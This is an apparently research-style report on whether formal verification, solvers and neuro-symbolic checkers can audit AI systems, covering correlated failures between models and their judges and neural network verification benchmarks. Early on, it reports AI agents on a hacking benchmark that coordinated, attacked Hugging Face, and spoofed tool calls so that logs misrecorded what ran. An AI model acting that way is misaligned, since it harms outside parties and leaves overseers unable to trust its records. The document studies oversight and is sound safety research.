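# Whether formal verification and neuro-symbolic methods can audit AI systems quickly and broadly enough

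## What an audit asks of an automated checker

An audit checks an AI system against stated requirements, so that someone other than its developer can rely on the result. People have done most of this work so far, by reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) observe in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that AI systems are now not only audited but increasingly do the auditing. Tools from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to state and prove how programs behave, are another candidate for this work. They can work without any learned parts, applying fixed rules to precise statements. Researchers disagree about whether such tools can keep pace with AI systems and whether they can handle the questions an auditor needs to ask.

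Audits are also becoming compulsory. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028. California's and New York's comparable laws have no such requirement, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

AI systems can also act faster than anyone can read. In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents (models that plan and act through software tools with little supervision) on a hacking benchmark, and many of them found a way to write to one another on an improvised message board. Some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over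 70,000 messages and files between the evening of July 8 and July 13, or about nine a minute. One person working around the clock and spending thirty seconds on each item would need more than three weeks to read them all.

The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of a single agent's run, and many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Three people spent six days on site. They handed much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR concedes that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) describes a milder version of the problem in medical research, where logs of reasoning steps and tool calls have grown too long for human review. It finds that automated checking helps there when someone can specify the expected behaviour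 in advance.

### Four things an audit may examine

People use "auditing an AI system" to mean at least four different jobs, and a checker that suits one may be useless for the others.

An auditor may examine a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A trained network is a mathematical function, so an auditor can ask whether its output stays within given bounds for every input in a given range. In 2020, answering such questions looked a long way off. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) listed three obstacles: there were few formal statements of how a learned model should behave, some systems did not fit any of the mathematical frameworks that verification tools used, and most real models were too large for the tools.

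Code and proofs that a model writes are easier to check. A program has a defined meaning regardless of who wrote it, so the auditor can apply the tools engineers already use on human code without understanding the model. These tools also work on the ordinary software around a model. Brundage and colleagues describe an analysis of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, that found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero in the training code.

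A checker can also audit the actions an agent takes, such as payments, emails and database changes. For this it needs a sequence of events and a rule about sequences, and it can treat the agent as a black box. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) distinguishes a monitor, which gives a verdict at each step while the agent runs, from a log auditor, which reviews the agent's actions afterwards. The paper notes that any monitor can also serve as a log auditor if someone replays the log to it one step at a time.

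All of this depends on records, which also need checking because the system under audit or its provider usually produces them. In the July incident, roughly 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had spoofed, so the log showed one command while the machine ran another. The cases that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Even an accurate record can mislead if it is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish a record's integrity (whether anyone could have altered it) from its coverage (what it records). They cite a register of public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's limit. A cryptographic fingerprint of such a reading is correct and makes tampering detectable, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page.

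### Proof, testing and the tools

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement. It requires a mathematical description of the system (called a "model", but unrelated to AI models), a specification that states precisely what the system must or must not do, and a proof that the description satisfies the specification in every case.

Suppose a short program decides whether a payment goes through. It receives an amount, which is a whole number between zero and about 4.3 billion, and a yes-or-no flag for approval. The specification requires that the program never release a payment above 10,000 when the flag is "no". There are about 8.6 billion possible inputs, so if a mistake in the code lets through exactly one forbidden amount, a million random tests have about a one in 8,600 chance of hitting it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026)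 repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

A proof instead treats the amount as an unknown, *x*, and splits the possibilities into three cases. If *x* is at most 10,000, the rule does not apply. If *x* is larger and the flag is "yes", the rule permits the payment. If *x* is larger and the flag is "no", the program reaches a line that refuses the payment. These cases cover all 8.6 billion inputs, and the same reasoning would work for infinitely many.

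However, "every case" means every case in the description. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that a guarantee is only as good as the model behind it. If the description leaves out a bank's second payment route, the proof remains valid, but money can still leave by that route. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof depends on: a property, a model, assumptions and abstractions, and a correspondence between the formal object and the deployed system. It argues that these boundaries are not a weakness, because they make the scope of the evidence open to inspection. That seems right, but somebody has to inspect that scope separately, because the proof does not check it.

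Solvers do much of the work of finding proofs. A solver takes a set of logical constraints and looks for values that satisfy all of them. To verify the payment program, an engineer has the solver look for an *x* such that *x* > 10,000, the flag is "no", and the program releases the payment. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample to the rule. If it reports that none exists, the rule holds. SAT solvers handle only true-or-false variables, while SMT solvers also handle arithmetic and other kinds of data.

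*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) defines a proof checker as a function C(φ, π) that takes a statement φ and a candidate proof π and returns 1 if π is a valid proof of φ in a chosen formal theory, and 0 otherwise. Checking takes no ingenuity, because the checker only confirms that each step follows by a permitted rule. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the best-known proof assistants, combine such a checker with a language for writing proofs. Donaldson calls the pairing of language models with proof checkers "a marriage made in heaven". The checker's verdict does not depend on where the proof came from, so a language model can write the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

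How far an auditor can rely on a verifier depends on two properties. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Designers often give up completeness to get an answer at all. Donaldson's tool GPUVerify looked for data races in programs for graphics processors. A data race occurs when two parallel threads access the same memory location with no ordering between them and at least one of them writes to it. These programs run thousands of threads, too many to model together, but a race always involves exactly two. GPUVerify therefore modelled an arbitrary pair and assumed that the other threads could do anything to the shared memory. A program with no race under that assumption has none in reality. But where safety depended on values that other threads had written, the tool gave false alarms, reporting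 races that could never happen.

A false proof is worse than a false alarm that wastes hours, because it defeats the purpose of the audit. A checker whose method is sound on paper can still have soundness bugs in its software. Donaldson and his collaborators built a testing tool, Equifuzz, that found both soundness and completeness bugs in major commercial checkers that hardware companies rely on to sign off chip designs.

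Neuro-symbolic methods pair a learned component with a logical one. In the system of Alamdari and colleagues, a language model reads each step of an agent's log and labels the events in it ("invoice received", "invoice paid"), and a fixed procedure then decides whether the labelled sequence breaks a rule. Their soundness theorem assumes that the labels are perfect, but a bad label can produce a wrong verdict even if the logic is flawless. A language model's errors matter less when it proposes proofs for a proof checker to judge, because a bad proposal only wastes time.

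### Speed and expressivity

Neither "speed" nor "expressivity" has a standard definition in this debate. Donaldson, for instance, uses "scale" to mean the size of proofs, the limits of algorithms, the labour of building tools for real programming languages, and the difficulty of finding and organising people who can use them. Here, speed means the time and cost of reaching a verdict, including preparation, relative to the pace of the actions or releases being audited. Expressivity means the range of audit questions an auditor can put to a checker without losing their meaning.

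Speed has to be assessed separately for three activities: preparation (describing the system and writing the specification), the search for a proof or a counterexample, and the checking of what the search found. Search has traditionally taken most of the effort. The seL4 operating-system kernel, a famous success of formal verification, has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, took 42,000 lines in its proof assistant. About 4,000 of those define what programs mean in the languages involved, which is preparation, and 32,000 are proof.

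A system also has to be verified again when it changes. When the seL4 team added one feature, re-verification took about a person-year. Donaldson quotes a 1979 critique in which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted this problem. They argued that real programs keep changing, and that nothing suggests a changed version is any easier to verify than the original. An auditor who faces a new release every few months could hardly spend a person-year on each. Automatic solvers are faster but unpredictable. Renaming a variable can make a proof that used to succeed time out, and engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that this brittleness grew with their codebase until it delayed deployments.

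Language models have made searching for proofs more practical. Donaldson dates the sharp improvement to the frontier models of late 2025, which helped him complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a system he had never used. This is one expert's testimony rather than a measurement, but he had earlier left most of the field for software testing because formal methods would not scale.

Preparation is harder to automate. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of language models that fix real software issues and prove their fixes correct, identifies properties that are hard to mechanise because they relate a formal object to an informal one. One is whether the specification matches the request in the issue. A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the specification is wrong. The study resorted to using language models as attackers to look for such mismatches, which means relying on a learned auditor again.

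How much preparation time matters depends on what the auditor examines. A rule about payments may take weeks to get right, but a bank can then apply it to millions of payments, and only the quick final check has to finish before each payment goes through. An annual audit allows months for the work. A specification for a single program that a model has just written is used only once, so all the work of preparing it goes toward one check.

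The more expressive a checker is, the harder it is to automate. A proof assistant can check any argument that a person or language model spells out in full, but fully automatic tools need narrower questions. For programs with unbounded memory, most interesting questions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every case. Questions about finite systems are decidable in principle, but each added component multiplies the number of states, so twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ combinations.

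### One loan agent, two requirements

An agent that handles loans for a bank might have to meet two requirements: "no payment above 10,000 without a recorded approval" and "customers are treated fairly".

The payment rule is close to an example that Alamdari and colleagues use, and it translates into logic almost word for word: for every payment *p*, if amount(*p*) > 10,000, then there is an approval *a* such that *a* refers to *p* and time(*a*) < time(*p*). A few lines of code can test a whole ledger against it. The formula may still miss part of what the rule means. Two unapproved payments of 6,000 to the same borrower would pass, and so would a larger payment approved by a clerk who had no authority to approve it. The bank can add conditions to cover both cases once someone has thought of them.

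Fairness has no such formula. The bank could demand that approval rates for two groups of applicants differ by at most five percentage points, or that applicants with the same income and debts get the same answer. A spreadsheet could check either. Yet an agent could pass both tests while steering older customers towards more expensive loans, or wording its refusals so that nobody thought to appeal. The checks would be fast and exact, but they would not establish that the agent was fair. It is debatable how many real requirements resemble the payment rule, and how many resemble fairness even after careful drafting.

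A loan officer can judge whether a customer was treated fairly, but cannot read 70,000 messages in a week. A language model can read them and give a view on fairness, but it may miss the same faults as the agent if the two share a substrate. Ghanem and Al-Bander use this term for the model family, training data, tools and hosting on which a system's behaviour depends. Fixed checks have no learned component to share with the agent, though in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) claims independence for them only within the classes of fault they cover. If those classes include most of the faults that matter, and the preparation can keep up with releases, audits could rely mainly on fixed checks. If the classes are narrow, fixed checks can still establish some facts firmly, but people and learned models will have to judge the rest.

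## Why auditors built on the same models miss the same faults

How much an automated auditor adds depends on both its error rate and whether it misses the particular mistakes that the audited system makes. Engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s, originally in teams of human programmers, and researchers have recently repeated some of that work with language models.

### How often a fault escapes both parties

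Ghanem adapts a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. Call the system under audit the builder, and let x be one of the inputs it handles, such as a specification to implement or a loan application to decide. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder makes a fault on x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses that fault if it is there. If nothing else links the two failures on a given input, the chance that a fault occurs and escapes is b(x)·t(x). Averaging over all the inputs the system meets in use (written E) gives:

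escape rate = E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The second step follows from the definition of covariance, which is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same inputs. Multiplying the builder's average fault rate by the checker's average miss rate leaves the covariance out. Eckhardt and Lee recognized that it is positive even when the two parties work independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that building both on the same models makes it larger. Training that leads the builder to treat a faulty pattern as normal leads a similarly trained checker to do the same.

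Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and that the builder and the checker each have a 1% chance of failing on an easy input and a 50% chance on a hard one. Each then fails on an average of 5.9% of inputs (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5). If their failures were independent, a fault would escape on 0.35% of inputs (0.059 × 0.059). The true figure is 2.5% (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5²).

The coincident-failure ratio, R, is the observed escape rate divided by the rate expected under independence. An R of 1 would mean independence, and in this example R is about 7. (Ghanem writes this ratio as ρ, which his later paper with Al-Bander uses for a correlation.) To measure R, an auditor divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's own faults by its miss rate on planted faults that the builder did not write. In the example, the checker misses 43% of the builder's faults but only 5.9% of planted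 faults, if the planted faults are spread evenly over the inputs. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 94% detection rate for this checker, which would badly mislead an auditor who relied on it, because the checker catches only 57% of the builder's faults.

### What a fixed check gains and gives up

A fixed check could replace the learned checker, catching every fault in 60% of cases and giving no verdict on the rest. If the cases it covers are unrelated to difficulty, it lets through 40% of the builder's faults, or 2.4% of inputs, and its R is 1. It does about as well as the learned checker, even though it misses 40% of planted faults and the learned checker misses only 5.9%. The fixed check is independent of the builder but covers fewer cases. Using both checks lets through 40% of the learned checker's 2.5%, or 1.0% of inputs, which is less than either lets through alone.

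The assumption that coverage has nothing to do with difficulty matters a great deal here. The same 60% can be worth almost everything or almost nothing, depending on where it lies:

| Share of inputs with an escaped fault | Coverage unrelated to difficulty | Check covers only easy inputs | Check covers all hard inputs and some easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned checker alone | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
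| Fixed check alone | 2.4% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Both | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.004% |

If the fixed check covers only easy inputs, it adds almost nothing to the learned checker, and its R rises to about 2.2 even though it shares no component with the builder. The absence of learned parts therefore does not guarantee statistical independence. A check that never flags anything misses every fault, planted or not, which gives it a good R of exactly 1, so an auditor needs to know both R and coverage.

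### Why more auditors may not help

Ghanem and Al-Bander describe shared failure with a correlation, ρ, between two parties' misses. It is 0 when the misses are uncorrelated and 1 when both parties miss exactly the same faults. (For a builder, a "miss" is a fault it makes.) If A misses with probability p_A and B with probability p_B, then:

Pr(both miss) = p_A·p_B + ρ·√(p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B))

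The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, so multiplying it by the correlation gives the covariance. When both parties miss with the same probability p, dividing the probability that both miss by p² gives R = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. The loan or coding system in the example above has ρ of about 0.39 and R of about 7.

For a given ρ, R grows as misses become rarer. With ρ at 0.4, R is 4.6 if each party misses 10% of faults and about 41 if each misses 1%. Better models let fewer faults through overall, but multiplying their error rates underestimates how many by a larger factor.

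An obvious remedy is to hire more auditors. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to agree. If n auditors have a correlation of ρ between every pair, their average verdict is only as steady as that of this many independent auditors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, no panel of any size is worth more than two independent opinions.

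The effective number describes the panel's average, but an auditor may care more about how often every member misses the same fault. To calculate this, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of common-cause failure from reliability engineering. With probability γ, a component that all the auditors share makes them all miss. Otherwise, each misses independently with probability q. The chance that all k auditors miss is therefore γ + (1 − γ)q^k. Adding auditors shrinks the second term towards zero, but the total never falls below γ. A single auditor without the shared component can therefore be more useful than any number of auditors with it.

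The correlation between pairs of auditors gives only an upper bound on γ. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44. In the common-cause model, γ is 4.6%, and nine auditors all miss 4.64% of faults, only slightly less than the 4.94% that two auditors both miss. Taiko Toeda, who replicated these calculations, pointed out that a model with no common cause, in which each fault has its own level of difficulty, fits the same two numbers. In that model, three auditors all miss 3.2% of faults, nine all miss 0.94%, and the figure keeps falling as the panel grows. Measurements on panels of three or more are needed to begin to distinguish the two models.

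### Programs written from one specification

N-version programming aims to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on each output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment, 27 students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 screening tests before it was run on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than independence predicts. The students shared no model or vendor, but many of them made mistakes on the same pieces of geometry.

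Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the screening. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. This comparison is lenient towards independence, because one very poor program failed 10,469 inputs and raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

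Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. But the very poor program accounted for over half of all the individual failures, and voting is good at removing a fault that only one member has. It was much less effective against the fault that many programs shared. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

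The published figures suggest that voting removed nearly every error except this shared fault. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each, and no group of three failed on more than 419. If all eighteen shared a fault affecting 419 inputs, 5,406 of the groups would contain at least two of them, and the wrong answer would win the vote on those inputs. This fault alone would cause an average of 131 failures per group across all groups of three.

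Hard geometry affects people and models alike, so this experiment cannot show how much a shared model adds. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea, using a larger experiment. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, and the researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Among the rest, a majority vote of five programs raised the proportion of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was 24%. The problems were the same, so sharing a model seems to explain the difference. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped.

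However, the best pair of different models reached a reliability of 0.97, lower than the 0.98 that the better of the two reached alone. On ordinary tests, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and this rose to 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Part of that rise may come from having about twice as many edge-case tests per problem, which makes the same correlation easier to detect.

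Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, most of the 34 programs made the same mistake of judging whether values on a grid were connected from totals such as the grid's size, ignoring how the values were laid out. Yet the 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. A low correlation between failed tests can thus hide a shared error in reasoning.

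### Models that judge other models

Those experiments compare builders with other builders, whereas an audit pairs a builder with a judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied that pairing directly. It first measured how similar models' answers to multiple-choice questions were, using (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is included to account for accuracy, since two models that are both right 90% of the time will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure also distinguishes two models that choose the same wrong answer from two that choose different ones.

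Nine models then marked the free-text answers of 39 models to the same questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of this arose because better models deserve higher marks, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large model from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Barring models from judging themselves is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

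Goel and colleagues also report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, the problem will get worse as people rely more on automated auditors. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of the others. The two results may be compatible, because Goel and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice answers, while the weaker models in the coding study shared crude faults, such as slow algorithms, that the strongest ones avoided. Neither study covers the most capable models of 2026, so the direction of the trend is still uncertain.

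Another common remedy is a panel of judges from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the formula for the effective number of votes gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%.

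All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. This matters if an auditor investigates whenever any judge objects, because a fault then escapes only when every judge misses it. Two independent judges with the same average error rate would both be wrong on about 106 items, and three would all be wrong on about 34. In this role, the nine judges were therefore equivalent to between two and three independent ones, slightly better than the figure of 2.18 suggests.

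Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The mean correlation between judges' errors was 0.389 across families and about 0.44 within them, and the highest for any pair was 0.603, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall mean to 0.456. Item difficulty, as measured by disagreement among people, explained little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the correlation fell to 0.060. Across three datasets, panels of ten people, simulated from the human labels, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

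These numbers may not apply directly to audits. Kohli tested sentence classification and choosing the better of two responses, which are very different from reading an agent's logs. Some of the sentences are also ambiguous, so a judge who disagreed with the human majority was not always wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. An auditor therefore still has little basis for assuming that nine models provide nine independent opinions.

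### How independent fixed checks really are

Ghanem argues that fixed checks are limited by their coverage, not by a lack of independence. This is right with respect to learned components, since a tool that tests whether a program writes outside its allotted memory has no training data and so cannot have picked up a language model's tendencies. But it can still be linked in other ways to the system it checks.

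One link between an AI system and its check is a shared data path. Suppose a bank's agent and the rule that limits its payments both read transactions through the same connector, and the connector silently drops everything after the first thousand. Neither the agent nor the rule can catch an unapproved payment among the dropped transactions. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore judge the independence of a fixed check by its data path. The bank could remove this link by giving the auditor a separate export from its ledger.

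A mistaken specification is harder to remove. The people who configure the agent and those who write the check may both read the bank's policy as limiting each payment, when it was meant to limit the total paid to each borrower. The check would then approve every payment that the agent got wrong for this reason. Using a language model to translate the policy into formal rules can reintroduce the shared errors that a fixed check was supposed to avoid.

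In Ron and colleagues' experiment, one check depended on how the missile specification was interpreted. The specification allowed two ways to compare angles, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a program compares numbers with a tolerance. The reference program that decided which answers were correct used one way, and some agents' programs used the other, so their answers counted as failures. If all the agents' programs had used the same way as the reference program, the tests would have found nothing, even if the specification's authors had wanted the other.

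If a developer runs a fixed check before release and repairs everything it finds, the remaining faults all lie outside the check's coverage. The product is safer, but an auditor who runs the same check will find nothing. A check with 60% coverage would miss 40% of planted faults and 100% of the developer's remaining ones, for an R of 2.5. To learn anything new, the auditor needs checks that the developer has not already used to fix the system.

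None of these studies measures R for fixed checks against learned builders. Ghanem outlines a suitable experiment but reports no results. Researchers would test three kinds of checker on the same known faults: those from the builder's own model family, those from other vendors, and those with no learned parts. They would then calculate R separately for each class of fault.

That calculation would often be uninformative for fixed checks. If a check catches every fault in a class, both miss rates are zero and R is undefined. If it covers none of the class, R is 1 even though the check is useless there. Collecting the faults that builders actually make and counting how many the check covers would be more informative.

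## Proving properties of a neural network from its weights

An auditor with a network's weights can use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network's output has some property for every input in a chosen range. This helps only if the verifier can handle networks of realistic size and the auditor can state the property in a form the verifier accepts.

That form is nearly always the same. Let f be the network, which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The auditor picks a set X of inputs and a condition ψ on the outputs, usually a linear inequality, and asks whether this is true:

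for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

The best-studied example is local robustness. If the network correctly labels a photograph "stop sign", X contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. The condition ψ is that "stop sign" still scores higher than every other label. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, express this condition as one number, the smallest margin between the correct label's score and any other label's, which must stay above zero.

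### Intervals, straight lines and case splits

In the simplest networks, all the difficulty of proving a property comes from units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds.

A toy network with two such units computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1. An auditor wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. This is true because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1.

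The method that needs the least computation tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative one. Here each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. The bound is correct but loose, because the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. The method ignores that both units depend on the same x, and in a deep network the resulting looseness grows from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" by over-approximating but work well in practice.

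Linear relaxation keeps the connection to x. Suppose a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The verifier then encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ from 0 to 1

In the toy network, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, so the proof succeeds. CROWN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, works backwards through the layers until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the input.

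Straight-line bounds can also be too loose. Suppose w = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on the same range, and the goal is to prove that w is at most 0.6. Its true maximum is 0.5. The verifier needs an upper line for the first unit and a lower line for the second, whose slope it can choose. A slope of 0 gives a bound of 1, a slope of 1 gives 1.5, and the best slope, 0.5, gives 0.75. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, but no slope can lower this bound to 0.6.

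Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is negative, both units output zero and w = 0. If x is zero or more, the first unit outputs x, and a lower line of slope 1 for the second gives w ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so w never exceeds 0.6. Splitting at x = 0 also makes the interval method work in the first example, because on each side one of the two units always outputs zero, so y is at most 1. But the verifier must then solve two subproblems instead of one.

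For a real network, the verifier keeps a queue of subproblems. It computes a bound for the first subproblem and discards that subproblem if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose input sign isn't yet fixed and adds two subproblems to the queue, one where the input is negative and one where it is not. When the queue is empty, the property holds. If the bound still fails in a subproblem where every sign is fixed, the verifier has found a real violation, because the network is then linear and the bound is exact. Branch and bound is therefore complete, whereas a verifier that stops after the relaxation is sound but sometimes returns "unknown".

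### Why the cases multiply

Each split can double the number of cases, so K open units can produce up to 2^K. The networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, have only 300 ReLUs each, but that allows up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Verifiers close most branches long before every unit has been split. Ren and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, on five image classifiers and recorded trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems, depending on the network.

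A unit needs no split if its bounds already show that its input is always positive or always negative. The number of units that remain open, meaning their bounds don't settle this, affects the difficulty of verification more than the size of the network does, and it can differ between two networks that behave identically. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems made up partly of networks that a program has rewritten to compute the same function with more open units. The rewritten networks are harder to verify.

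A cleverer splitting rule is unlikely to remove the worst case. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in their paper on the Reluplex verifier that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The proof shows that a ReLU network can encode any 3-SAT puzzle, in which the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list of clauses like "a or b or not c".

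To encode a 3-SAT puzzle as a ReLU network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 0 when a and b are false and c is true, the only case that breaks the clause, and 1 otherwise. The inputs could also take values in between, such as 0.5, but a second output can detect these using x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Proving that no input satisfies every clause while keeping the second output at zero amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

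This result concerns the worst case, and problems that arise in practice can be much easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware have together made solvers for a closely related family of NP-hard problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four of the thirteen tools solved them all.

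### What verifiers managed in 2026

Developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020. In the competition, a question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a set of related questions normally gets six hours in total. Each tool runs on one rented cloud machine with at most one graphics processor (GPU). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Its results varied widely from one kind of network to another:

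| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | about 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
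| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Complete verifiers do not start failing at one particular network size. They left some questions unanswered on fully connected networks with seven layers of 250 units, yet α,β-CROWN answered every question posed about VGG-16, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves few units open. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are the hardest networks for their size. The two in the competition have two or three layers each, and their proposers had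 already simplified them to make verification feasible. Even so, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 77 of 200 questions. Besides ReLU, transformers contain several other nonlinear operations that the verifier must bound.

These rates do not estimate how often an audit would succeed. The transformer and CIFAR-100 question sets exclude questions that a plain relaxation could settle, so the remaining ones are harder than average. But they were all chosen because a verifier might plausibly answer them.

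*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 25 sets of questions. A year later there were thirteen tools and 30 sets, with the same winner and the same six-hour budget. The largest network, VGG-16, first appeared in the 2022 competition, and the transformers in 2023. The field has broadened faster than it has moved to larger networks.

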